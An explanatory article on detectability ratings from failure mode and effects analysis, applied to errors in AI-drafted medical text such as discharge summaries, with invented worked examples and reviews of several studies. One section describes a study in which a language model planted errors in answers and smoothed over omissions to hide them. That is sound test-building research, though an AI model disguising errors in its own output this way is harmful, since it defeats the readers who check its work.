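# Detectability ratings for AI errors: how hard an error is for a user to notice before it affects a decision

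## What a detectability rating measures

A detectability rating scores how hard an error in AI output is to notice before someone acts on it. Engineers have long rated machine failures this way, and hospitals have done the same for failures in their procedures. Researchers have recently applied the rating to text written by language models, especially summaries of medical records. A person usually reads such text before it affects a decision and is expected to catch its mistakes, some of which are much easier to notice than others.

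### The engineering method behind it

The detectability rating comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the specific ways each part of a design or procedure can fail (the failure modes) and works out the consequences of each. It then rates how often each failure will happen, how bad the result will be, and how likely somebody is to catch it in time. IEEE's overview, *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, calls these ratings occurrence, severity and detection. Engineers multiply the three to get the risk priority number, which they use to decide where to put effort first.

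The method began in the US military. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* traces it from a 1949 military manual to NASA's Apollo missions, then to Ford after the troubled launch of the Pinto, and then to the US veterans' hospitals. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) instead credits NASA with inventing it, although NASA was not founded until 1958. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that some authors credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, when both Ford and Toyota were already using it.

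Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is the same exercise with a ranking added. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), written for military equipment, based the ranking on a combination of severity and probability only. In a separate worksheet column, the analyst described how an operator would learn of the failure, such as through a warning light, an audible alarm or a sensor, or noted that nothing would reveal it. In one of the Reliability Analysis Center's worked examples, an aircraft radio's antenna stops receiving and the built-in test equipment sounds an alarm. Many later analyses give detection a numerical rating instead.

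The 1980 standard excluded software, and its method was adapted to AI-written text in two later steps. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) rebuilt the method for the veterans' hospitals, because staff who tried the industrial version on care processes found that its generic definitions of severity, occurrence and detectability did not fit. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) then adapted all three ratings to hospital discharge summaries that a language model had written from real patient data in Geneva.

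### A discharge summary with three errors

A discharge summary is the document a hospital sends to a patient's own doctor when the patient goes home. Physicians already use AI drafts of these summaries. TechTarget reported on a ten-week study in which an AI tool covered 384 discharges, and physicians put its text into the final document in 57% of cases.

Take an invented example. A 72-year-old man enters hospital with pneumonia on 14 March and goes home on 19 March. On the first day he has a dose of amoxicillin, a penicillin, and comes out in a widespread rash with swelling of the face. The ward team records a new penicillin allergy and treats him with doxycycline instead. He also takes bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. His pulse falls too low, so the team cuts the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg a day. A language model drafts the summary from the hospital record, a hospital doctor signs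 it, and it goes to his family doctor. It reads smoothly and contains three errors:

- It gives the admission date as 14 March and the discharge date as 9 March.
- It lists bisoprolol at 5 mg once daily. This is an ordinary dose, and it is the one the family doctor already has on file.
- It has no mention of the penicillin allergy. It reports a course of doxycycline, a common treatment for pneumonia, so the text has no visible gap.

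The date is an output-visible error, which a reader can recognise from the page and ordinary knowledge. The dose is a source-dependent error, which reads as plausible and can be recognised only by checking the source, here the hospital record. The allergy is an omission, which is information that matters to the decision and is in the source but missing from the output.

### What counts as catching an error

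Detectability is the chance that a person discovers an error before it affects the decision. A higher detectability score, however, usually means that the error is harder to notice. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids this confusion by calling its score "lack of detectability".

The words "before it affects the decision" set a deadline for noticing the error, but sources define that deadline differently. IEEE sets it at the moment the failure reaches the end user. DeRosier and colleagues define a detectable hazard as one "discovered before it interferes with completion of task". Laus, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs*, allow more time, defining detectability as the probability that somebody discovers the error before it affects the patient. Suppose the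 family doctor renews the bisoprolol at 5 mg and a pharmacist queries the dose the next morning, before the man has taken a tablet. The error was caught under the chemotherapy study's definition but missed under one that ends at the prescribing decision. Under IEEE's definition, the last chance to catch it passed when the hospital sent the summary. Ratings can't be compared unless each has a stated deadline.

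Severity is separate from detectability. A summary that listed bisoprolol at 500 mg would describe a potentially fatal dose, but almost any doctor would notice it. The missing allergy could also kill, and nothing on the page would alert the doctor to it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) kept the two apart by having a clinician classify 178 failures of an AI medication reviewer according to the harm likely to follow if somebody carried out the system's recommendation without further review. Without that condition, a rater might mark an error as mild because "the doctor would spot it", and an analysis that also scored detectability would then count it twice.

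Detectability is also separate from frequency. *CARE* (2026), which describes a software safety layer for medical summaries, collects published error rates. Omission rates range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters. Rates of unsupported additions (statements that nothing in the source backs, often called hallucinations) range from 1–2% in controlled note-writing to 42% when measured as the share of summaries with at least one. This difference in units explains part of the spread. But these rates count only errors that evaluators found, and they don't measure how many of those errors a busy doctor would have noticed from the summary alone.

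Software can find errors that people miss. *CARE* is one attempt at this, and *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) gives a clear example. An AI summary of a patient's home readings stated that blood pressure "remained within normal limits" on a day when the systolic pressure was abnormally high. A program that compared the summary's claims with fixed thresholds in the data flagged the contradiction at once. A clinician who had only the summary would have found the same error very hard to detect, because the false sentence was fluent and confident.

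DeRosier and colleagues have a separate category, "effective control measures", for safeguards that protect the patient even if nobody notices the error. Their example is a hospital gas cylinder. If each gas has its own pattern of connector pins, the wrong cylinder will not fit, even if the nurse is not paying attention. A cylinder with no label is an obvious hazard, because the person connecting it can see that something is wrong. Prescribing software that blocks penicillins for allergic patients works like the connector pins. It would not help the man with pneumonia, though, because his allergy is new and the summary left it out, so the family doctor's system has no record of it.

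Discovering an error after it has caused harm does not count as detection in this sense, even if people learn from it. If the family doctor prescribes amoxicillin in May and the man's face swells again, everyone will soon find the omission. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) offers a framework for reviewing errors after harm. Two clinicians used it to classify five illustrative cases by trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. One case was a failure to recognise the danger of taking methotrexate daily when the schedule is weekly. Such reviews are a good source of failure modes but a poor source of detection rates, because the errors that reach them are mostly the ones every reader missed. Reports of close calls have the opposite bias, since they consist largely of errors that somebody caught. An estimate of detectability needs caught and missed errors in their true proportion,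 which neither kind of report provides.

### The same error with a different reader

Detectability depends on the error itself, and just as much on who is reading, what material they have and how much time they have.

In the wrong-dose example, the error is fairly easy to find for the hospital doctor who signs the summary, who can quickly open the record and may remember cutting the dose that week. The family doctor has only the summary and an old medication list that shows 5 mg, so the most natural check will confirm the mistake. A pharmacist whose task is to compare the hospital's drug chart with the summary line by line will probably find the error if given twenty minutes, but might miss it with two minutes and six other patients.

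The missing allergy ranks the readers differently. The family doctor is unlikely to notice the omission. The patient, who remembers his face swelling, may be the most likely to notice it, if he sees the summary and knows that it should list allergies.

Engineers faced a version of this problem early on. The Department of Defense defined a detection mechanism as the means by which an operator can discover a failure in normal operation, or a maintenance crew can discover it through some diagnostic action. The date error is like a failure the operator can discover, since ordinary reading is enough, while the dose error requires something like the crew's diagnostic work because somebody has to open the record and compare. A single score of "hard to detect", given without specifying the reader, could describe either situation, and two honest raters could disagree about it simply because one pictured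 the ward and the other the family doctor's surgery.

### Three steps to a catch

The chance of catching an error in time breaks into three steps:

P(caught in time) = P(reader looks) × P(notices, given a look) × P(acts in time, given noticing)

As an invented example, suppose 70% of readers look where an error would show, 60% of those who look notice it, and 90% of those who notice it act before the decision goes ahead. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378, so about 62% of errors get through, even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time.

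Where a reader has to look depends on the error. The dates can be checked at the top of the page, though most readers will pass over them. The dose has to be checked against the hospital record. If only one family doctor in ten asks for the record and the other two figures stay the same, the chance of catching the error drops to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.05. Training those doctors to compare drug lists perfectly would raise it to 0.09 at most, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. To catch the allergy error, the reader must first think to look for something the page doesn't mention.

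People may skip a check even when a rule requires it. In the Italian cancer department that Laus and colleagues studied, a second operator was supposed to check each chemotherapy dose, but staff often left the check out. One of the team's remedies was to formalise it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system offers, can weaken the first two steps because readers may look less often and less critically.

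The third step is easy to forget. The 1980 military standard gave it a separate entry, in which the analyst described what the operator would do about the failure and considered probable wrong responses. Users can also respond wrongly to errors in text. A family doctor who notices that the man's discharge date is five days before his admission date might try to fix the error by changing the admission date to 4 March, which makes the dates consistent but leaves both wrong. Or the doctor might query the bisoprolol with the ward and get an answer only after the prescription has gone out.

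The formula is exact as long as each factor describes the people who got through the previous step. This may not hold when the figures come from different sources. Suppose half of all readers are careful and half are hurried. Careful readers look 90% of the time and notice 80% of the errors they look at, while hurried readers look 50% of the time and notice 40%. In an experiment that makes everyone look, 60% will notice the error. In ordinary work, careful readers make up more than half of those who look, so about 66% of those who look notice it. With the third step still at 0.9, the true chance of a catch is 0.41, but combining the experiment's 60% with the 70% who look in practice gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.38. The gap is small with these invented figures, but it grows when readers differ more. It reverses if the people most likely to look are the least able to recognise errors, as could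 happen if a clinic assigns checking to its newest staff member.

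## How engineers and hospitals score detection

To score how likely people are to miss an error, a team needs a scale with an anchor for each number, which is a description of when to give that score. Anchors vary widely. An error that people miss 15% of the time scores 2 out of 10 on one published hospital scale and 8 out of 10 on another.

### Anchors in words and in percentages

The simplest scales define each score with a single word. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of dispensing at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, used the scoring from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), which adapted its version of FMEA from that of DeRosier and colleagues. Raters ask whether staff would detect an error before it reaches the patient, and answer "always" (1), "likely" (2), "unlikely" (3) or "never" (4). Severity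 and frequency are each scored from 1 to 5, so the highest possible RPN is 100.

A team can use this scale without data, but almost every real error fits one of the two middle words. TM Magazine, a publication for healthcare professionals, describes similar levels as detection "on most occasions" and "on only a few occasions". The first phrase covers both an error that people miss 1% of the time and one that they miss 40% of the time, and neither phrase covers an error that they miss half the time.

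Radiotherapy departments often use percentages instead. *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), sets out a ten-point scale based on how often a failure goes undetected through the whole course of treatment. A failure scores 1 if that happens in 0.01% of cases or fewer, 3 at 0.5%, 5 at 2%, 7 at 10%, 9 at 20% and 10 above 20%.

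A 10 on this scale means that staff miss the failure in more than 20% of cases. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, mistakenly wrote that it means staff detect the failure in at most 20% of cases. Its 2022 preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, gives the correct definition. An error that people miss half the time is rated 10, but would not be under the 2024 wording.

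Other teams use the same ten numbers with different percentages. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, a failure scored 1 if staff detected it more than 90% of the time. The score rose by one for each drop of ten percentage points in the detection rate, up to 10 for failures detected less than 10% of the time. The table shows how four errors would score on the three scales, taking the medication scale's words literally.

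| Share of errors that people miss | Radiotherapy scale (1–10) | Intensive-care scale (1–10) | Medication scale (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 15% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The radiotherapy scale suits a process with several strong checks, where the difference between missing 1% and missing 10% of failures matters a great deal. It gives every miss rate above 20% a score of 10, including both rates in the earlier invented example, about 62% and about 95%. The intensive-care scale scores them 7 and 10. A scale that distinguishes between high miss rates is more useful for text that one busy person reads once. Bednarczyk and colleagues wrote their own anchors for AI-drafted discharge summaries.

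Another approach bases the score on the type of safeguard. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* gives a 1 to automatic detection that also prevents the danger, a 5 to detection that depends partly on a human or is not always active, and a 10 to a failure with no mechanism to detect it in time. An engineer can assign these scores by inspecting the equipment. But such a scale can't separate errors that a reader finds easy to notice from errors that the same reader finds almost impossible to notice. If a doctor must read and sign every AI draft, the impossible discharge date and the missing allergy would both score about 5, because the safeguard is the same for both.

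### A medical AI system as one step in a process

Mercolli and colleagues used the radiotherapy scales to rate an AI system inside a simplified clinical process. A scanner produces images of a cancer patient, an AI model marks possible tumours, and a physician or a board of physicians interprets the result and decides on treatment. The model takes no action on the patient. The example lists three reasons why its output might be wrong:

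| Cause of the wrong output | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

A non-robust model can give wrong results when its input changes slightly. Its occurrence score is only 3 because the authors expect no deliberate attack and assume the right kind of input. Severity is 8 because a tumour the model fails to mark could lead to the wrong treatment. Detection is 10 because nobody may notice the unmarked tumour if no experienced specialist reviews the images before the treatment decision. Improper input, which is data outside the range the model can handle, has a detection score of 3 because the authors expect the result to look wrong to whoever reads it.

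The non-robust model's RPN is eight times as high. Dividing the scores pair by pair shows where the eight comes from:

240 / 30 = (3/2) × (8/5) × (10/3) = 1.5 × 1.6 × 3.33 = 8

Detection contributes the largest factor to the difference between the two RPNs. If both failures had a detection score of 3, the RPNs would be 72 and 30, and the ratio would fall from 8 to 2.4. So most of the priority that the analysis gives to the non-robust model depends on an unmeasured judgement about what physicians would notice. The preprint warns against using its scores as a reference for a real analysis.

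These scores describe the process before anyone adds safeguards. Huq and colleagues recommend starting that way so that existing checks, which may be misplaced or ineffective, don't distort the analysis. The team then adds checks and scores the process again. In the AI example, a wrong prescription occurs only if the model's output is wrong and the physicians fail to recognise it. Mercolli and colleagues suggest measures such as better training, enough reading time and a second signature on the decision, and would then lower the detection score.

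Under these anchors, the detection score would fall from 10 to 3 only if physicians missed no more than one wrong output in 200. If they went from missing every wrong output to catching four out of five, they would prevent 80% of the harm. But missing 20% still scores 9, so the RPN would fall from 240 to 216, a drop of 10%.

Teams sometimes lower the score just because a check happens more often. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient* concerns tests of the metal leaves that shape a radiotherapy beam. Experts gave the monthly test a detection score of 4. The weekly test was four to five times as frequent, so the team assumed that the chance of detection rose by the same factor and lowered the score by two points. That is reasonable if a later test can find the fault as well as an earlier one. It would be a mistake for the bisoprolol dose if the extra check were a second doctor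 reading the same summary without the hospital record, because that doctor would be no better able to find the error than the first.

### What the multiplication assumes

A product of three scores has a clear meaning if each score works like a quantity, so that a 10 means twice as much as a 5. But detection scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without fixing the distance between them. Huq and colleagues describe their scales as closer to logarithmic than linear. On their detection scale, a 5 means that 2% of failures are missed and a 10 means that more than 20% are, at least a tenfold rise. On their occurrence scale, a 5 means a frequency under 0.2% and a 10 means one over 5%, at least a 25-fold rise.

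In the AI example, multiplying the scores understates how much more often one error goes undetected than the other. An occurrence score of 3 stands for a frequency of about 0.05%, and a detection score of 10 means that more than 20% are missed. Wrong outputs from a non-robust model would go undetected in at least 0.0005 × 0.2, or one case in 10,000. For improper input, the figure is 0.0002 × 0.005, or one in a million. The first is at least 100 times as frequent as the second, but the products of the two scores, 30 and 6, differ only by a factor of five. If the scales were exactly logarithmic, it would be correct to add the scores, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

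The RPN gets the order right here, but it doesn't always, and the order can depend on the detection scale. In an invented example, one failure has an occurrence score of 5 and a severity score of 6, and staff miss it 15% of the time. Another scores 4 and 5, and staff miss it 55% of the time. With the radiotherapy detection scale, the first failure has the higher RPN, at 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 against 4 × 5 × 10 = 200. With the intensive-care scale, the second does, at 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 against 5 × 6 × 2 = 60.

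Multiplication also gives many different failures the same number. Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. Improper input has an RPN of 30, but so would a catastrophic failure that almost nobody could overlook, with occurrence 3, severity 10 and detection 1. *A Modified Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for Linear Accelerator Quality Assurance* reports that at Peterborough City Hospital in England, some of the most severe failures of a radiotherapy machine ranked low because their overall RPNs were low. The hospital modified the method to give clinical severity more influence.

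A catastrophic error that is easy to notice may deserve a low rank, since people will usually stop it. If an AI summary lists bisoprolol at 500 mg, with occurrence 3, severity 10 and detection 1, the RPN is 30. If the summary gives the wrong ward name and causes some wasted phone calls, with occurrence 4, severity 2 and detection 10, the RPN is 80. According to the radiotherapy anchors, the ward error would get through at least 4,000 times as often as the fatal dose (0.001 × 0.2 against 0.0005 × 0.0001). The RPN order is right only if several thousand rounds of wasted phone calls are worse than one death, and few people would accept that. This trade-off is hard to see because the severity scale treats a 10 as only five times as bad as a 2.

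The low rank also depends on the detection score being correct. If staff would miss 2% of the 500 mg doses rather than 0.01%, the danger is 200 times as great as the team believed. Many teams therefore let severity override the RPN. Huq and colleagues sort the failures once by RPN and once by severity, and mark every step with a severity of 8 or more, regardless of its RPN. *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams* uses a stricter threshold, classing a failure as high risk if its RPN is above 125 or its severity is above 5.

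A severity override works only if severity scores differ. DeRosier and colleagues found that they kept scoring failures at 10 under the standard industrial definition, because a failure in care is likely to injure someone. The override would then flag every failure, and the risk priority number (RPN) would vary only with occurrence and detection.

### Harm depends on when somebody finds the error

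Multiplying the scores also requires severity and detection to be separate. Huq and colleagues separate them by defining severity as the effect on the final outcome if nobody detects or corrects the failure. This avoids double counting, but it treats detection as all or nothing. Their own example of a badly positioned patient doesn't fit, because the harm ranges from negligible to severe depending partly on when during treatment somebody notices. Radiotherapy usually takes many sessions, so an error found after the second has done far less damage than one found near the end.

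The wrong bisoprolol dose can show the size of the problem, with invented figures. Say that the hospital doctor finds half of such errors before signing, which causes no harm. A pharmacist finds 30% before the patient takes a tablet, at the cost of a delay (1 unit of harm). The family doctor finds 15% after two weeks of dizziness (20 units), and nobody finds the last 5% until the patient collapses (100 units). The expected harm per error is the sum, over all the stages, of the chance of discovery at that stage times the harm done by then:

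(0.50 × 0) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.15 × 20) + (0.05 × 100) = 8.3

A team that assumes the worst outcome for every missed error will get a different estimate, which depends on when it counts an error as missed. If it counts every error that reaches the patient, 20% are missed and the estimate is 0.20 × 100 = 20, which is far too high. If it counts only errors that nobody finds before the collapse, 5% are missed and the estimate is 5, which is too low because it excludes two weeks of dizziness. A team can score severity independently of detection only when the harm arrives all at once, as it might in a fatal allergic reaction to a penicillin injection. Otherwise, it needs a separate severity score for each stage at which somebody might find the error.

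An error's size also links its severity, occurrence and detection scores. Huq and colleagues plotted a hypothetical case in which larger errors are rarer, more harmful and easier to notice, and the RPN was highest for medium-sized errors. Drug doses in an AI summary probably follow this pattern. If the correct dose of bisoprolol is 2.5 mg, an error of 2.6 mg would hardly matter and a doctor would catch 500 mg, but 5 mg is large enough to do harm and ordinary enough to go unnoticed. "Wrong dose" is therefore too broad a failure mode for a single detection score.

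In *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) used their clinic's own records to score errors in the outlines that staff draw around organs on a scan. The clinic had recorded every faulty outline, including trivial ones, so occurrence and detection both came out at 10, with severity at about 2. In an earlier consensus, professionals had rated errors that mattered clinically and gave scores of 6, 5 and 6.2. The products, 200 and 186, are close even though the two groups rated different kinds of error. Kim and colleagues recommend writing the severity into the definition of the failure before collecting any data. For an AI summary, the failure could be defined as "a dose twice the correct one but within the usual range".

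### Replacing the product with a decision tree or a table

Healthcare FMEA, the version that DeRosier and colleagues designed, has no detection score. A team rates severity from minor (1) to catastrophic (4) and probability from remote (1) to frequent (4), and reads a hazard score between 1 and 16 from a grid. It then works through a decision tree:

1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If not, is this step a single-point weakness, meaning that its failure alone would make the system fail or cause an adverse event? If the answer to both is no, stop.
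2. Does an effective control measure already exist? If so, stop.
3. Is the hazard so obvious that it needs no control measure? If so, stop. If not, look for causes and remedies.

Detectability appears only in the last step, as a yes-or-no question. Because a minor hazard can't score above 4, teams normally drop a trivial hidden error, such as the wrong ward name, before asking how visible it is. They can still drop a catastrophic but obvious error at the last step, but *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (2021), a guide from the VHA National Center for Patient Safety, tells them to write down their reason whenever they stop on a hazard scoring 8 or more.

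Suppose a hospital drafts so many summaries with AI that the impossible discharge date, the doubled bisoprolol dose and the missing allergy each turn up several times a year, which makes all three "frequent". The date error is minor, so its hazard score is 4, and the team stops there unless the date is a single-point weakness. The doubled dose could lengthen a hospital stay, so it is moderate and scores 8. The missing allergy could kill, so it scores 16. The dose and allergy errors have no effective control and are not obvious from the summary, so the team looks for remedies for both.

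The tree also has weaknesses. The numbers in the grid are still products of two ordinal ratings, although this matters less when the team mainly needs to know which side of 8 a hazard falls on. The probability ratings count events per year, so nearly every error from a tool that writes thousands of documents will fall into the top category. And a yes-or-no question can't capture partial improvement. If a new display raised the share of wrong doses that doctors catch from 5% to 70%, the answer to the third question would still be no.

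In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint FMEA handbook that kept the three ratings but replaced their product, the RPN, with an action priority. The team looks up its combination of severity, occurrence and detection in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection, so easy detection offsets a severe outcome less than it does in the RPN. The priority for each combination is still a matter of judgment, and those judgments were made for cars. The method has since been used in hospitals. In *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*, a working group of German medical physicists applied a risk matrix, the RPN and the action priority to the hazards of one breast radiotherapy technique, explaining each step for first-time users.

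### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Defenders of the RPN reply that it was never meant to measure risk exactly. Huq and colleagues call it a "relative surrogate" for risk and use it to select roughly the top 20–25% of steps in a process for attention. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* tells beginners not to worry about the perfect score because "it does not exist". It adds that two groups may well produce different analyses because every department works differently, but that each analysis will still point to the places that need attention.

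This defence is sound when the gaps between RPNs are wide. In the medical AI example, the detection score for the non-robust model would have to fall from 10 to 1 before its RPN dropped below the 30 for improper input. Raters could disagree over whether it deserves a 6 or a 10 without changing which problem the clinic tackles first.

Ranking failures by risk priority number (RPN) is much harder to defend when raters disagree about the order, and they can disagree even within one department. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, two independent teams of pharmacists spent two months analysing the same dispensing process at the same hospital. Giving a patient somebody else's prescription card and failing to check the patient's clinic registration number each got an RPN of 20 from the first team and 6 from the second. Failing to check the date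 of the prescription and the patient's age got 16 from the first team and 24 from the second. Both teams gave 8 to filling a prescription at the wrong counter. Of these four failures, the two that the first team ranked highest were the two that the second ranked lowest, which differences between departments can't explain.

The totals don't show what the teams disagreed about. On the ISMP Canada scale, six combinations of scores multiply to 20. One describes a severe, rare error that staff would never detect (5 × 1 × 4), and another describes a severe, fairly common error that they would always detect (5 × 4 × 1). The hospital needs a better check for the first error and a way to prevent the second. If it keeps only the RPN, it can't tell which error it has, so the worksheet should also include the detection score and the reader and deadline that the raters had in mind.

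## Rating scales for AI-written text

Researchers who evaluate AI-written medical text usually count its errors, and some also rate the harm those errors could do. Very few rate how easily a reader would notice them. Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of AI summaries of health records. Half of the studies analysed the summaries' failures, but only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients. That study used risk matrices, which usually rate the likelihood and severity of a harm but not how easily the error can be detected.

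### The Geneva framework

Bednarczyk and colleagues built their framework to fill this gap. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from published research and brainstorming. The final list has 14 failure modes, sorted into categories. The panel also turned the three standard FMECA ratings (occurrence, severity and detectability) into five-point ordinal scales.

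The team then tried the framework on 36 discharge summaries. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had written them from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. By the end, their agreement was "moderate-to-substantial" on which failure modes were present and "good" on the severity and detectability scores. They rated the framework's usability at a mean of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

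Reviewers can apply a detectability scale to AI-written text, find it usable and give broadly similar scores. But the 36 summaries covered only four patients, an average of nine each, and reviewers who keep seeing the same case may agree more than they would on unfamiliar ones. The improvement between rounds could be due to a clearer framework or to growing familiarity with those four records. The study's abstract does not include the wording of the five detectability levels, or any rule for separating errors that are visible in the text from those that can only be found by checking the patient's record.

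That separation matters because a reviewer needs the record to find a wrong dose or a missing allergy. The reviewer must then score the error's detectability by predicting whether somebody without the record would have noticed it.

Errors that no reviewer finds get no score, and they are likely to be the hardest to notice. Suppose a set of summaries contains 50 easy errors that should score 2 and 50 hard ones that should score 5, so the true average is 3.5. If reviewers find 45 of the easy errors and 25 of the hard ones, the recorded average is (45 × 2 + 25 × 5) / 70, or about 3.1. This lower average makes the summaries look safer than they are, even though every recorded score is correct.

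### An illustrative five-point scale

The author wrote the scale below as an illustration, and the wording is not the Geneva group's. It assumes the reader is the family doctor, who has the summary and the practice's file and must notice an error before the next prescription.

| Score | What the reader would need in order to notice the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary reading, because the error stands out |
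| 2 | Careful reading, with the knowledge the reader already has |
| 3 | Something else the reader has to hand, such as an older file or a memory of the patient |
| 4 | The hospital record, and the page gives a reason to ask for it |
| 5 | The hospital record, and the page gives no reason to ask for it |

Output-visible errors score 1 or 2, and source-dependent errors and omissions score 3 or more. In the invented discharge summary, the impossible discharge date scores 2. The bisoprolol dose error scores 5 because the family doctor's file also shows 5 mg. It would score 4 if the summary had mentioned the man's slow pulse, since a careful doctor might then wonder why nobody had reduced the dose. The missing penicillin allergy also scores 5.

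For the hospital doctor who signs the summary and remembers the patient, the dose and the allergy would both score 3.

A team can use this scale without any data, but it rates what a reader would need to do to notice an error, not how many readers do it. If 19 out of 20 family doctors skip the dates, the date error gets through 95% of the time despite its score of 2. An error that scores 4 might get through only half the time if half the doctors are puzzled enough to ring the ward. The order of the levels is a guess until somebody tests it on real readers.

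### A difficulty label from the model that planted the error

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a much quicker scheme, in which a language model does the rating. They were studying whether users' comments help a chatbot correct its answers, so they needed answers with known errors. They took 500 difficult questions, largely on programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer:

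- one with a cause and its effect swapped
- one with a crucial detail missing
- one with a name, number or other key item replaced by a plausible wrong one
- one with a logical relationship reversed, such as "true" for "false".

In the same response, Gemini had to explain its change and label the error's "detection difficulty" as low, medium or high. The label had to depend only on how easily a general reader would notice the mistake, and Gemini had to give a one-sentence reason for it. A high label means the error is hard to notice, as does a high detectability score.

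This scheme avoids the problem of unfound errors, because a model plants each error in a known place. It is also cheap enough to use on 2,000 faulty answers. Its weak point is that the label is supposed to describe a "general reader", who may notice less than the person who asked the question. In one of the paper's examples, a database command should delete inactive accounts, but the faulty version leaves out the condition about inactivity and deletes every account. Someone who has never written a database command would see nothing wrong, while an experienced programmer, who is more likely to have asked the question, might spot the danger at once.

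The model is also rating how well it hid the errors. For omissions, its instructions were to smooth over the surrounding text so that the gap would not be immediately obvious, so a low label would mean it had done this badly.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report no results by difficulty label and did not compare the labels with what human readers noticed. Their two annotators, who could see the original answer and an explanation of each planted change, checked whether the change had made the answer wrong. They confirmed an error in 92.2% of the 64 samples from the difficult questions, but in only 59.4% of the 32 from a separate set of creative-writing tasks. The remaining creative-writing samples were still acceptable answers, so they contained no error for a difficulty label to describe.

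### What the rater already knows

Other results from the same study suggest how much a rater's view of an error depends on what the rater is given. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the original and faulty answers side by side, it preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. The researchers also gave models only the faulty answer and asked for a better one, without saying that anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 49.2%.

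These figures measure detection only indirectly because the models differ, a rewrite can remove an error by accident, and a model can detect an error but fail to fix it. Even when told exactly what to change, Qwen3-8B succeeded only 80.8% of the time. Still, a rater with both versions on screen could reasonably call nearly all of these errors easy to notice, though about half remained after the small model's revision.

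A small hint also helps. Qwen3-8B repaired 59.5% of the errors when told only that the answer was wrong, not where. People who rate an error's detectability have a much bigger hint, because they already know what the error is.

Comparing two texts is most useful when they are otherwise almost identical. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash repaired the error when it had the user's comment and failed without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two rewrites, which differed in many other ways, and preferred the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people also struggled greatly with such comparisons, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. A doctor comparing a discharge summary with a hospital record faces a task more like this than like the side-by-side test, since the two documents differ almost everywhere.

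Physicians who annotate medical text also have an advantage over ordinary readers. In its reader study, *MedVAL* (2025) told physicians to compare the AI output with its source text and list any inconsistencies that affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety. One of the six error categories was a claim missing from the output. A physician with the original open can reliably identify such omissions. A family doctor reading the same output has no original to compare it with and no instruction to look for gaps, so the annotation can show that a claim is missing, but not whether the family doctor would notice.

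A model used as the rater may have a specialist's knowledge of drugs and can read a long record in seconds, so the errors it catches are a poor guide to what a tired doctor would catch. It may also be weakest on the errors that matter most. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of rewrites by the smaller model, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could repair only with the user's comment. A model that overlooks an error in a summary may likewise misjudge how serious or how well hidden that error is.

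Models and clinicians can differ even on severity, which has firmer clinical reference points than detectability. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models graded facts in a benchmark for AI clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and a clinician graded 20 of them without seeing the models' answers. The grades matched for 14 facts and were never more than one step apart, but the clinician agreed with only three of the seven that the models had called critical. This is a rough result from only 20 facts, but it suggests that the models called too many facts critical. Nobody has published an equivalent check for the low, medium and high detectability labels. A clinician's opinion would not be enough for one, because it would also be a prediction about what other people notice.

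### Scores for harm alone

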